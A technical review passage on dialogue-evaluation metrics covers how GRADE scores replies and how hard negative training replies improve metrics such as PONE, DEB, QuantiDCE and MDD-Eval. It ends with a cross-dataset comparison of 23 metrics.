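GRADE finds the keywords with an extractor from *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2019). The extractor ranks words by part of speech and by TF-IDF, a formula that favors words frequent in one text but rare across the collection. In that paper's chats between strangers, it found about two keywords per utterance. For example, it took "parks" and "health" from a remark about walking in parks for good health. With two utterances of context and one reply, a typical graph would have only about six nodes.

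GRADE then adds information about each keyword's surroundings in ConceptNet. It averages the Numberbatch vectors of ten concepts one link away from the keyword, and separately those of ten concepts two links away:

node vector = own vector + (W₁ · one-link average + b) + (W₂ · two-link average + b)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, all of which training adjusts. The node for "exercise" might then include some information from "gym" and "health". Common words often have more than ten neighbors, and Huang and colleagues don't specify how the program picks ten of them. *Augmenting End-to-End Dialog Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* reports that Twitter messages contained an average of 2.8 ConceptNet concepts and matched an average of 150 statements, or more than 50 per concept.

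The edges of GRADE's small graph run only between context keywords and reply keywords, because the metric has to judge how the two fit together. The weight of an edge is

weight = 1 / (number of links on the shortest ConceptNet path between the two words)

The table applies the formula to the treadmill example, with invented path lengths.

| Context keyword | Path to "eat" | Weight | Path to "exercise" | Weight |
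|---|---|---|---|---|
| treadmill | 3 links | 0.33 | 1 link | 1 |
| dog | 2 links | 0.5 | 2 links | 0.5 |
| outdoors | 3 links | 0.33 | 2 links | 0.5 |

The formula uses the knowledge graph crudely, counting links but ignoring their labels, so a word is as close to its antonym as to its synonym. It is also undefined when the context and the reply share a keyword, because the path then has no links, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

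### Graph attention and the final score

GRADE then uses a graph attention network to turn the small graph into a list of numbers that it can combine with BERT's output. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Graph Attention Networks* and tested it on citation networks and protein data. In each layer, the network updates every node's vector with information from the node's neighbors. A small trained function compares the node with each neighbor and produces a relevance score. The network converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the neighbors' vectors.

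GRADE's addition is to multiply each raw score by the edge weight before computing the shares. Take the node "treadmill", and suppose that "exercise" and "eat" both get a raw score of 2. Leaving out a step that rescales the edge weights, the products are 2 × 1 = 2 for "exercise" and 2 × 0.33 = 0.67 for "eat". The share of "exercise" is then

e² / (e² + e^0.67) = 0.79

and "eat" gets the remaining 0.21. Without the edge weights, each would have received half. The multiplication is meant to favor nearby concepts, but it does so only if the raw scores are positive. When they are negative, a small edge weight brings the product closer to zero, and the more distant concept gets the larger share.

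Each node collects information from its neighbors and combines it with its own previous vector. GRADE does this in three layers, each with four parallel sets of attention weights. Because edges run only between context and reply, one layer passes information only between the context's keywords and the reply's. With more layers, "treadmill" and "dog" can also influence each other through the reply. During training, GRADE randomly removes some edges at each step to keep the nodes' vectors from becoming too alike.

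GRADE then averages the vectors of all the nodes and passes the average through one more layer to get a single vector for the graph. It joins this vector to BERT's summary vector for the context and reply, and three final layers convert the combined vector into a score between 0 and 1.

### Training on wrong replies that resemble the right one

Yeh and colleagues describe ConceptNet as an input to the GRADE model; it does not supply the training examples. GRADE therefore needs ConceptNet every time it scores a reply, whereas BLEURT needs its translation and entailment models only during training. Users have to extract keywords from new conversations before running GRADE on them, and the code that Huang and colleagues released includes a program for this.

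GRADE's designers built its training data without human ratings, by adding wrong replies to conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of written English dialogues about everyday life. They split its 11,118 training conversations into 59,264 pairs, each with a two-utterance context and the real reply. For each pair they automatically chose two wrong replies, which gave 118,528 training examples, each made up of a context, a real reply and a wrong one.

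RUBER's training used randomly drawn replies as its examples of wrong answers. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with this method. Many random replies are off topic and too easy to reject, such as "I play tennis" in answer to "Do you have a car?" Others are acceptable, since a common sentence such as "I don't know" can answer almost anything.

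Sato and colleagues built multiple-choice questions to test dialogue systems. For the wrong options, they looked for utterances that shared content words with the real reply, had five crowd workers rate each one, and removed those that could pass as acceptable answers. In one example, the correct reply comes from a person who is about to photograph strangers and asks whether the camera needs focusing. All three wrong options also contain the word "focus", but in senses unrelated to cameras. A simple program that compares content words chose the right reply in 46 percent of these questions, compared with 67 percent when the wrong options were random utterances. Guessing would give 25 percent.

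Huang and colleagues adapted the idea to training a metric, with two ways of choosing a wrong reply:

- **Lexical sampling** uses the search software Lucene to retrieve utterances from the training set that are related to the real reply, then takes the one in the middle of the list.
- **Embedding-based sampling** draws 1,000 utterances at random, finds the five whose BERT vectors are most similar to that of the real reply, and picks one of the five at random.

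They left out the human check, which would have been expensive for 118,528 examples, so some of the "wrong" replies are probably acceptable. Training on those replies teaches GRADE to score good answers low. The sampling methods may reduce this problem. Taking the middle of the search results avoids the closest matches, and a random sample of 1,000 utterances will usually miss the nearest paraphrases in a collection of this size. The paper doesn't report how many of the chosen replies were acceptable.

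Choosing wrong replies by their similarity to the real one also makes the graph less useful in training. If the real and wrong replies both have "focus" as their only keyword, they produce identical graphs for the same context, and only the BERT branch can distinguish them.

### A loss that fixes only the order

GRADE uses the same loss as RUBER, with a margin of 0.1. The loss is 0.1 minus the real reply's lead over the wrong one, or zero if the lead is 0.1 or more. Three pairs of scores show what this leaves open:

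| Real reply | Wrong reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the real reply scores 0.15 higher than the wrong one, so training leaves the scores unchanged, even though both are high in one row and low in the other. A real reply with a score of 0.30 can therefore rank far below a wrong reply to another context with a score of 0.80. The loss never compares replies to different contexts, so it sets the order within each pair without putting scores on a common scale across contexts.

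People who rate replies from 1 to 5 do apply roughly the same scale to every conversation, and a correlation over many conversations depends on that consistency. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation of GRADE and link it to variation in the metric's agreement with people between training runs. Some of them later co-wrote *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which proposes training with more than two levels of quality as a remedy.

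### Ratings for 1,200 replies

To test GRADE, Huang and colleagues collected new human ratings through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Workers rated the coherence between a context and a reply from 1 to 5. Each survey had five such questions and one attention check, and the team discarded surveys that failed the check. In the final data, 217 workers gave 11,910 ratings to 1,200 context–reply pairs, or about ten ratings per pair, compared with one per reply for ADEM.

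Yeh and colleagues count 300 pairs with contexts from DailyDialog, 600 from ConvAI2, in which strangers chat as assigned characters, and 300 from EmpatheticDialogues, in which people talk about emotional situations. GRADE was trained only on DailyDialog, so the other two collections test whether it works on new kinds of conversation.

Two fairly simple systems supplied replies for all three collections: Transformer-Ranker, which picks an existing utterance, and Transformer-Generator, which writes its own. For ConvAI2, the team added replies from two stronger systems, BERT-Ranker and Microsoft's DialoGPT.

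### GRADE and BLEURT compared

The table gives results for the two simpler systems. Each number is the average of four turn-level correlations with the human ratings, one Pearson and one Spearman for each system. BERT-RUBER is the version of RUBER that uses BERT.

| Metric | DailyDialog | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.127 | 0.136 | −0.034 |
| ROUGE | 0.149 | 0.168 | −0.022 |
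| ADEM | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| BERTScore | 0.168 | 0.290 | 0.041 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.184 | 0.203 | −0.080 |
| BLEURT | 0.284 | 0.221 | 0.090 |
| GRADE | 0.294 | 0.579 | 0.298 |

GRADE has the highest average correlation on all three collections, but its lead over BLEURT on DailyDialog is 0.01, which is too small to be meaningful. If the 300 replies divide evenly between the two systems, each correlation is based on 150 replies, and a correlation near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.08. When Huang and colleagues trained GRADE five times from different random starting points, its average on DailyDialog was 0.281, slightly below BLEURT's 0.284.

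The leads on ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues are much too large to be noise. They are also the more impressive results, because GRADE wasn't trained on either dataset. GRADE also led on the stronger systems. For DialoGPT's replies to ConvAI2 contexts, GRADE had a Pearson correlation of 0.487 and BLEURT 0.273. For BERT-Ranker's replies, the figures were 0.502 and 0.133. GRADE's correlations were somewhat higher on the two simpler systems, at 0.535 and 0.606.

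It isn't clear why GRADE did about twice as well on ConvAI2 as on DailyDialog, the source of its training data. People in ConvAI2 talk mostly about their characters' jobs, families and interests, so their utterances may contain more of the concrete keywords needed for the graph. The ConvAI2 replies may also have differed more in quality, which would make them easier to rank. GRADE's performance also varied widely on other teams' rated replies, where Yeh and colleagues found Pearson correlations from 0.12 to 0.68.

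The comparison with BLEURT is an unfair test of the two training methods because BLEURT wasn't made for dialogue. Its low scores on ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues are good evidence that a dialogue metric should take the context as input. But they can't show whether GRADE does better because of the graph, because of the harder wrong replies, or just because BERT processes the context and reply together.

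### Wrong replies mattered more than the graph

Huang and colleagues' ablations provide better evidence on that question. The team trained each version of GRADE five times and tested it on the DailyDialog replies. The table gives the average of the same four correlations and its standard deviation over the five runs.

| Version | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full GRADE | 0.281 | 0.008 |
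| Without edge weights based on ConceptNet paths | 0.273 | 0.007 |
| Without the averages over ConceptNet neighbors | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| Without the whole graph branch | 0.254 | 0.024 |
| With random wrong replies | 0.215 | 0.023 |

Using BERT alone, without the graph, lowers GRADE's correlation by 0.027, or 10 percent. Keeping the graph but training on random wrong replies instead of the harder ones lowers it by 0.066, or 23 percent.

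The evidence for the graph is also statistically weaker. Its contribution is about as large as the standard deviation between runs of the version without it, and with five runs each, the difference is only just significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary t-test. The drop from using random wrong replies is clearly significant in the same test. The graph may make the results more stable, since the full version varied much less between runs than BERT alone.

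Each part of the graph branch matters even less. This is not surprising, because knowledge from ConceptNet enters the branch in three places: the edge weights, the neighbor averages, and the Numberbatch vectors. If either of the first two is removed, the Numberbatch vectors still place related words close together.

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of neighbors and concluded that ten at one link and ten at two links worked best. The results hardly support such a precise choice. Using only the ten nearest neighbors gave 0.265 and twenty gave 0.267, both slightly lower than the 0.269 without any neighbors. Twenty at each distance gave 0.273. The team also made this choice using the same rated replies on which it reported GRADE's DailyDialog results, which gives the metric a small advantage there.

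Training with random wrong replies hurt GRADE almost entirely on one system. Its Pearson correlation fell from 0.364 to 0.237 for Transformer-Generator, but only from 0.227 to 0.225 for Transformer-Ranker. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is uncertain how far the benefit of harder wrong replies extends to other systems. The team also didn't test lexical and embedding-based sampling separately, so the results don't show whether GRADE needs both.

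The main limitation of the ablations is that they all used DailyDialog, where GRADE did no better than BLEURT. The graph might have contributed more on ConvAI2, where GRADE's lead was largest. But good results there don't require a graph, because the later metric by Ye and colleagues uses BERT without one and outperformed a retrained GRADE.

### Replies that GRADE misjudges

Huang and colleagues give two examples of GRADE failing, with its scores converted to the human raters' 1–5 scale. In one, a speaker says they gave thanks despite difficulties, and the system replies, "Thats what you should do." People rated this reply 4.10 on average, but GRADE gave it 2.56. The extractor found no keywords in the reply, so the graph contained only words from the context and had no edges. Short replies made of common words are frequent in casual conversation, and they give the graph branch no keywords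 to compare with the context.

In the other example, one person is nervous about a big exam and the other wishes them good luck. The next reply should come from the person taking the exam, but the system wishes the other speaker good luck. People rated the reply 2.89, while GRADE gave it more than 4. The reply would have been a fine answer to the first utterance, and its keywords fit the topic.

The graph can't detect this kind of error because it puts the keywords of both context utterances into one group, without recording who used which. BERT receives the utterances in order and could in principle learn to detect the error. But the training program selects wrong replies from the whole collection, so it would seldom pick one that would have fit the same conversation one turn earlier.

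A reply can also get a high score by repeating what the other person said. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a customer who wants a plane ticket to London is asked whether it should be round-trip or one-way, and replies with the same question. This reply, too, is on topic but wrong, because it doesn't answer the question. People rated it 2.10, while GRADE rated it 4.52.

GRADE's training and human test data are also limited to contexts of two utterances. A reply can fit the last two utterances perfectly but contradict something the system said ten turns earlier, or ask a question the user has already answered. GRADE had no training examples of such errors, and the raters who judged its test replies could not have noticed them.

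## Better wrong replies for training dialogue metrics, 2020 to 2022

In GRADE's ablations, the choice of wrong replies mattered more than the knowledge graph. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams focused on that choice, selecting wrong replies from existing conversations, having people write them, or generating them with language models.

### Why harder wrong replies help, and how they can backfire

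Like RUBER, any network trained on random wrong replies learns mainly to check whether a reply is on topic. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) point out in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that replies from real systems tend to be on topic, so such a metric will miss many of their errors.

Wrong replies that resemble the right one make this shortcut useless, but as with GRADE's wrong replies, some may be good answers. Researchers call these false negatives. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022) hypothesizes that better methods of finding hard negatives also find more false negatives.

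Random selection also produces some false negatives, especially short replies that fit almost anywhere. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, avoided short replies for this reason. People checked 500 of the remaining random replies and confirmed that 95 percent were irrelevant.

A simple precaution is to limit how similar a wrong reply may be to the right one. One training set in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) uses only wrong replies whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.95 with the right reply's, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The upper limit excludes near-copies, but not good answers that use different words.

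### PONE: closer wrong replies and more right ones

PONE is a reference-free metric based on BERT-RUBER. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *PONE*, changed both the wrong and the right replies in the training data. For each real reply, their program draws a group of candidates at random and measures how similar each one's BERT vector is to the real reply's. It then picks a wrong reply with these probabilities:

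probability of a candidate = e^(its similarity / t) / Σ over candidates e^(similarity / t)

The constant t, called the temperature, controls how strongly the program prefers similar replies. Suppose three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At t = 1 their probabilities of being chosen are nearly equal, at 37, 33 and 30 percent. At t = 0.1 they are 67, 24 and 9 percent. PONE worked best with t between 0.05 and 0.1.

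In one example, the real reply is "My wife is coming to get me." Random selection produced "Are you serious?", while PONE's method produced "Yes. She is meeting a client." The risk is that a supposedly wrong reply may be acceptable. In another example, the real reply forecasts a week of rain, and the supposedly wrong one is "It may rain again later today", which would often answer the same question just as well.

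Lan and colleagues also wanted more than one right reply per context, so they had a dialogue model write five more. Some of these are bad, and a procedure called the label filter is meant to identify them. They train the metric on all the data, use it to relabel the generated replies, and train it again, repeating until the labels stop changing. Because the metric checks its own training data, its mistakes may go uncorrected.

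To test PONE, three volunteers rated 100 replies from each of several dialogue systems. The table shows Pearson correlations averaged over four of these tests, two in English and two in Chinese.

| Training data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Random wrong replies (BERT-RUBER) | 0.37 |
| Similar wrong replies | 0.42 |
| Random wrong replies and generated right ones | 0.48 |
| Full PONE | 0.50 |

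The extra right replies added about twice as much as the better wrong ones. The filter's benefit is less certain. When the wrong replies were random, the filter raised the correlation in three of the four tests but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.35 in the fourth.

These tests used only one preceding message as context. With longer contexts, PONE's lead over BERT-RUBER shrank to between 0.05 and 0.06. Lan and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to long contexts being vaguer in meaning.

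### DailyDialog++ and DEB: wrong replies written by people

The most reliable way to get replies that are on topic but wrong is to have people write them. For the DailyDialog++ dataset, Sai and colleagues collected five such replies for each of 11,429 contexts from DailyDialog. They call these replies adversarial because the writers designed them to fool a metric. The writers had to choose words from the context and use them, or closely related words, in a reply that made no sense there. Two other people then checked each reply and removed or changed any that were acceptable or borderline, and one more person made a final check. The dataset also includes five additional good replies for each of 19,071 contexts.

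In one context, someone calls push-ups "a piece of cake" and boasts of doing 30 a minute. A good reply is "Start your timer, here we go," while an adversarial one is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

Sai and colleagues used the dataset to test a new metric, DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT). They first trained BERT further on most of a collection of 727 million Reddit contexts paired with real replies, plus an equal number of random wrong replies. They trained it to predict hidden words and to tell real replies from random ones, then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++. The table shows the percentage of replies each version classified correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

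| Training | Right vs. random replies | Right vs. adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| With Reddit | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| With Reddit, then DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| With Reddit, then DailyDialog++ with adversarial wrong replies | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| With Reddit, then DailyDialog++ with both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The second row is the best evidence that the type of wrong reply matters more than the amount of data. Training on hundreds of millions of conversations improved accuracy on random replies by 11.5 points, but on adversarial replies by only 1.7. When Sai and colleagues added just 500 adversarial replies to the random ones in fine-tuning, the share of adversarial replies that DEB recognized rose from 45.6 to 70.9 percent.

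The 92.7 percent in the last row probably overstates how well DEB judges whether a reply fits a conversation. The same team wrote the training and test replies under the same instructions, so DEB may have learned the writers' habits. Length is also a clue, since the adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1.

Sai and colleagues also compared DEB with human ratings of 500 replies from five dialogue systems. The Pearson correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.27 for a large version of RUBER. But they report this result only for DEB trained on random wrong replies, so it doesn't show whether training on adversarial replies makes a metric agree better with human ratings.

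### Seven types of error

Gupta and colleagues tested that question directly and also looked for a cheaper source of adversarial replies. They began by examining on-topic but inappropriate replies from systems that write text, systems that retrieve it, and the writers of DailyDialog++. They found seven types of error:

| Error | Preceding utterance | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | "I am so happy that you are doing okay." | "My friend is always happy." |
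| Wrong time | "What are you going to do on Monday?" | "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." |
| Contradictory or stray detail | "Did you enjoy your stay?" | "I enjoyed the concert a lot." |
| Wrong speaker | "What starting salary would you expect here?" | "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." |
| Doesn't follow from the context | "What would you like for main course sir?" | "I know very well how to make noodles" |
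| Wrong kind of response, such as an unsuitable emotion | "I can't find the paper clips." | "Ok, great work." |
| Poor language | "Do you have mixed drinks available here?" | "This order is divided by 16 divided for main main ones of order." |

GRADE's mistake in the exam conversation, where the wrong person wished the other good luck, is a wrong-speaker error. According to Gupta and colleagues, wrong speakers and wrong times are frequent in retrieved replies, while poor language is frequent in generated ones. The other four error types are frequent in both.

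### Generating the errors automatically

Gupta and colleagues developed two methods that use GPT-2, a language model that writes text word by word. Each method combines material from the real context with an unrelated conversation.

Mask-and-fill starts with a sentence that suits the context, such as the real reply, an earlier utterance or a retrieved one. It blanks out at least two parts of the sentence, and GPT-2 fills the gaps. GPT-2 is trained to fill such gaps using the correct context, but it gets an unrelated context when producing wrong replies. In one example, a hotel asks a guest about their stay, and two parts of the reply "I enjoyed a lot at the hotels" are blanked out. Given an unrelated context, GPT-2 puts "marriage" in the last gap, so the reply is no longer about the hotel.

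Several filters reduce the risk of false negatives. The program prevents GPT-2 from putting the original words back and divides the probability of closely related words by 100. It also discards sentences with fewer than two content words and results that differ too little from the original. Another language model then helps select the more fluent versions.

Keyword-guided generation writes a new reply from scratch. GPT-2 first learns to write a reply from a context and a few keywords. To create a wrong reply, the program gives GPT-2 one to three keywords from the real context but an unrelated conversation to continue. For example, when the real context asks how long it took to get a license, GPT-2 receives the keyword "license" and a conversation about visiting a park, and writes "We will bring our license and documents." In the version that did best, the program also replaces about half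 of the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "christmas". The method has no separate filter and relies on the unrelated conversation to make the reply wrong.

*Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which a dialogue model answers a garbled version of the conversation.

### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in correlation

Gupta and colleagues trained several versions of the same BERT-based network, each with different wrong replies. All the versions except the first combined random wrong replies with harder ones. The researchers measured each version's accuracy on DailyDialog++ and compared its scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies to DailyDialog contexts. Most of the rated replies came from dialogue systems, and 100 came from people.

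| Harder wrong replies in training | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, random | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| Retrieved by shared words (BM25) | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Simple token swaps | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Keyword-guided | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.348 | 0.371 |

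Mask-and-fill raised accuracy on adversarial replies by almost 10 points and lowered it on random replies by one point. But it raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings by only 0.04, so the metric accounts for 11 percent of the variance in those ratings, up from 9 percent.

One likely reason is that every item in the accuracy test contains an error designed to be hard to detect. Such errors may be much less common in the rated replies, so detecting them better changes few scores. Some of the rated systems were also fairly weak, and a metric trained on random replies can already detect off-topic answers.

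The two tests also measure different abilities. For accuracy, the network only has to separate right replies from wrong ones. People rate replies by degree, and a network trained only on "right" and "wrong" replies has no examples of mediocre ones.

The results for token swaps support the explanation based on error types. This method makes small changes to a correct reply, such as swapping pronouns, names or numbers, or negating the sentence. It didn't help on the adversarial replies, which are whole sentences about something else, not slightly altered good replies. Yet its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was the second highest in the table. Gupta and colleagues say this is because replies from real systems contain more of the contradictions and factual inconsistencies that token swaps imitate.

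They give a similar explanation for why keyword-guided replies did better than human-written ones. People find it hard to imitate a machine's mistakes, especially wrong speakers, unsuitable responses and poor language. The people writing replies for DailyDialog++ weren't allowed to use poor language, because the final check required correct grammar.

This is plausible, but the lead may simply come from wider coverage, since people had written adversarial replies for only 9,259 of the 16,900 training contexts, whereas a program can produce them for every context. The lead of 0.034 is also not much larger than the standard error of a single correlation on 1,500 replies, about 0.02. The lead of keyword-guided replies over random ones, 0.086, is much less likely to be due to chance.

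### How many "wrong" replies are good?

Gupta and colleagues had three people look for false negatives among 500 wrong replies from each of five sources. The counts were lower than one might fear:

| Source of wrong replies | Good replies among 500 |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 2 |
| Mask-and-fill | 3 |
| Keyword-guided | 4 |
| Random | 5 |
| Retrieved by shared words (BM25) | 10 |

Harder replies therefore don't have to contain more false negatives. Both generation methods produced slightly fewer than random selection, probably because they are designed to add something that doesn't belong. Retrieval only selects similar replies and has no step that makes them wrong.

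These counts depend heavily on the judges. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) repeated the check in *PNEG* and found that 2.4 percent of mask-and-fill replies were acceptable, four times the rate in the earlier check. They also found that 1.4 percent of human-written replies were acceptable, compared with 0.4 percent in the earlier check.

Lee and colleagues' own method uses the much larger language model GPT-3. They show it two contexts with human-written adversarial replies, then ask for five irrelevant replies that contain keywords from a new context. This costs about three cents per context, roughly a tenth of the cost of having people write the replies. The judges considered 52 percent of GPT-3's replies hard to recognize as wrong, compared with 41 percent for mask-and-fill. But 4.2 percent were actually acceptable replies, the highest rate of false negatives in that check. Without examples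 in the instructions, GPT-3 produced acceptable replies more often, and the network trained on its replies did worse.

Lee and colleagues tested the wrong replies by training networks to pick the right answer from six options. When the wrong options were adversarial, a BERT network trained on random replies alone chose correctly 67 percent of the time. Accuracy was 86 percent with mask-and-fill replies, 94 percent with GPT-3 replies and 95 percent with human-written ones. When the wrong options were random, all four versions scored about 87 percent, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge this lack of benefit as a limitation. They didn't compare the networks' scores with human ratings, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that correlation with those ratings might not rise as much as accuracy did.

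### QuantiDCE: three levels of quality

The methods so far divide replies into right and wrong. QuantiDCE (Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation), the metric by Ye and colleagues that uses BERT without a graph, ranks adversarial replies below good ones but above random ones, because they at least relate to the context. Each training example from DailyDialog++ has five random, five adversarial and five good replies.

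The loss for this stage has three parts. One requires the average scores of the levels to be far enough apart:

separation loss = Σ over pairs of levels max(0, 0.3 × levels apart − difference in average score)

If the random, adversarial and good replies average 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the lowest two levels are 0.2 apart instead of the required 0.3, so this part of the loss is 0.1. The other two pairs are far enough apart and add nothing. A second part of the loss keeps the scores within each level close together, and a third puts the levels in the right order. When Ye and colleagues left out the third part, the metric still separated the levels but in reverse order, and its correlation with human ratings became −0.49.

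This loss also produces scores that are more comparable across contexts than GRADE's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and good replies must average at least 0.6 more than random ones, so in every context the good replies must average at least 0.6 and the random ones at most 0.4.

QuantiDCE then learns from human ratings of only 300 DailyDialog replies, taken from the GRADE project. Ye and colleagues used 270 for training and 30 for validation. A large network can memorize so few examples, so they added a penalty for moving the network's internal values away from those it had learned in the first stage. The table shows Pearson correlations on the ConvAI2 replies, also from the GRADE project.

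| Version | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Full QuantiDCE | 0.554 |
| Without the human ratings | 0.531 |
| Without the three-level stage | 0.373 |
| With human ratings but no penalty | 0.272 |

Most of the metric's success comes from the three-level stage, and fine-tuning on the ratings adds only 0.023. Without the penalty, fine-tuning makes the metric much worse. That version had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings it was trained on, but only about half of the full metric's correlation on ConvAI2. Even with the penalty, the network needed about 70 percent of the ratings to match its performance before fine-tuning.

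Ye and colleagues also trained on the same replies with only two levels and a ranking loss. Adding the middle level raised the correlation from 0.507 to 0.554 on ConvAI2, but only from 0.399 to 0.412 on EmpatheticDialogues.

GRADE, retrained on DailyDialog++, reached 0.496 and 0.350 on the two sets. These results may understate GRADE, since the original version exceeded 0.496 on three of the four ConvAI2 systems taken separately.

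### MDD-Eval: a teacher for new kinds of conversation

DailyDialog++ covers only everyday conversations, and having people write adversarial replies for every other kind would be expensive. In *MDD-Eval* (MDD stands for multi-domain dialogue), Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) avoid this expense by using two networks, a teacher and a student. They train the teacher on DailyDialog++ and use it to label automatically produced replies from other collections, then train the student on those labels.

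The teacher learns to classify a reply as good, adversarial or random. Zhang and colleagues then created new replies for contexts from the collections DailyDialog, ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and TopicalChat (in which people exchange factual knowledge). Their program dropped, shuffled or repeated words, translated replies into German and back, drew random utterances, and applied mask-and-fill. They also had two dialogue systems write replies.

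The teacher gives each reply a probability for each of the three classes, and the program discards the reply if no class reaches 70 percent. The program can also remove false negatives, which are good replies that mask-and-fill produced by accident, if the teacher identifies them as good. However, the teacher was trained only on everyday conversations, so it may give a wrong class a high probability in other kinds of conversation.

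About 2.6 million context-reply pairs remained, and the student trained on 600,000 of them. It was trained to predict the teacher's labels, predict hidden words, and give similar outputs when noise altered a reply. Its score for a new reply is the probability it assigns to the "good" class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on six sets of rated replies. The table gives Spearman correlations for the teacher, for a student trained only to predict the labels, and for the full student.

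| Test replies | Teacher | Student, labels only | Full student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.579 |
| PersonaChat (similar to ConvAI2) | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.621 |
| TopicalChat | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.520 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.345 | 0.404 | 0.374 |
| Movie dialogues | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.537 |
| Twitter | 0.249 | 0.258 | 0.227 |
| Average | 0.371 | 0.442 | 0.476 |

The student's average is well above the teacher's, even though all its labels came from the teacher. Both are the same size, so the gain must come from the new data and the additional training tasks. The largest improvement was on TopicalChat, which was in the student's training data but not the teacher's. On Twitter, which was in neither's training data, the full student did slightly worse than the teacher. The method extends a metric's coverage mainly to the kinds of conversation that its designers include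 in the training data.

Training on more varied conversations was not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues retrained GRADE and two other metrics on all four collections, using each metric's own method of choosing wrong replies. Their averages ranged from 0.317 to 0.379, and GRADE's was slightly lower than before.

DEB, which had the best average of the older metrics (0.407), beat the student on movie dialogues by 0.649 to 0.537. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Reddit conversations used to train DEB may have included discussions of movies, but GRADE scored 0.612 on the same test without any Reddit data. A likelier explanation is that the movie test uses randomly sampled replies, which a metric can judge fairly well by topic alone.

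The choice of test sets may also make the metrics look better than they are. Guided by Yeh and colleagues' comparison of 23 metrics on ten datasets, Zhang and colleagues used only sets on which most leading metrics had already done fairly well.

The student model still makes some of the mistakes that better training data was supposed to prevent. In one DailyDialog conversation about a bus pass, it gave a high score to "I don't know", which people considered inappropriate. It also gave a high score to a suggestion about a bookstore, which had little to do with the bus pass, apparently because a suggestion suited the previous utterance.

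## The 2021 comparison of 23 metrics, from single replies to whole conversations

Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten data sets from different sources, whereas most teams had tested their metrics on data they had collected or chosen themselves. GRADE was among the best at scoring single replies, but neither it nor the metrics closest to it in performance correlated more than very weakly with people's ratings of whole conversations.

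### 23 metrics on ten data sets

The 23 metrics include BLEU, ROUGE, BLEURT, GRADE, PONE and DEB. They also include USR, which combines models for five qualities of a reply, and USL-H, which combines scores for how understandable, sensible and likable a reply is. Eight of the data sets contain ratings of single replies, one (DSTC9) has ratings of whole conversations, and one (FED) has both.

Yeh and colleagues converted the data sets to a common format, ran each metric's software on them, and correlated the scores with the human ratings. The table shows Pearson correlations for single replies. An asterisk marks values that are not significant at the 5 percent level.

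| Source of the rated replies | GRADE | BLEURT | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE project, ConvAI2 | 0.566 | 0.125 | GRADE, 0.566 |
| GRADE project, DailyDialog | 0.278 | 0.176 | DEB, 0.337 |
| GRADE project, EmpatheticDialogues | 0.330 | 0.087* | DEB, 0.356 |
| USR project, TopicalChat | 0.200 | 0.216 | USR, 0.412 |
| USR project, PersonaChat | 0.358 | 0.065* | USL-H, 0.495 |
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.119 | 0.326 | BERTScore, 0.369 |
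| PredictiveEngage project, DailyDialog | 0.600 | – | USL-H, 0.688 |
| HolisticEval project, DailyDialog | 0.678 | – | GRADE, 0.678 |
| FED | 0.134 | – | DynaEval, 0.319 |

GRADE's correlation is positive and significant on all nine sets. Four metrics have nearly the same average correlation across these sets, with GRADE and USL-H at 0.36 and USR and DEB at 0.35.

BLEURT usually does worse than GRADE, as expected, since it doesn't take the context as input. DSTC6 is the clear exception. ROUGE-L also does well on that dataset, so comparing a reply with a reference seems to suit the data. The conversations are customer-service exchanges, where good replies may resemble one another more than in casual chat.

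BLEURT has no results on FED or DSTC9 because it needs a reference answer. Both sets come from live conversations, and nobody wrote down what the system should have said at each point.

### The FED and DSTC9 conversations

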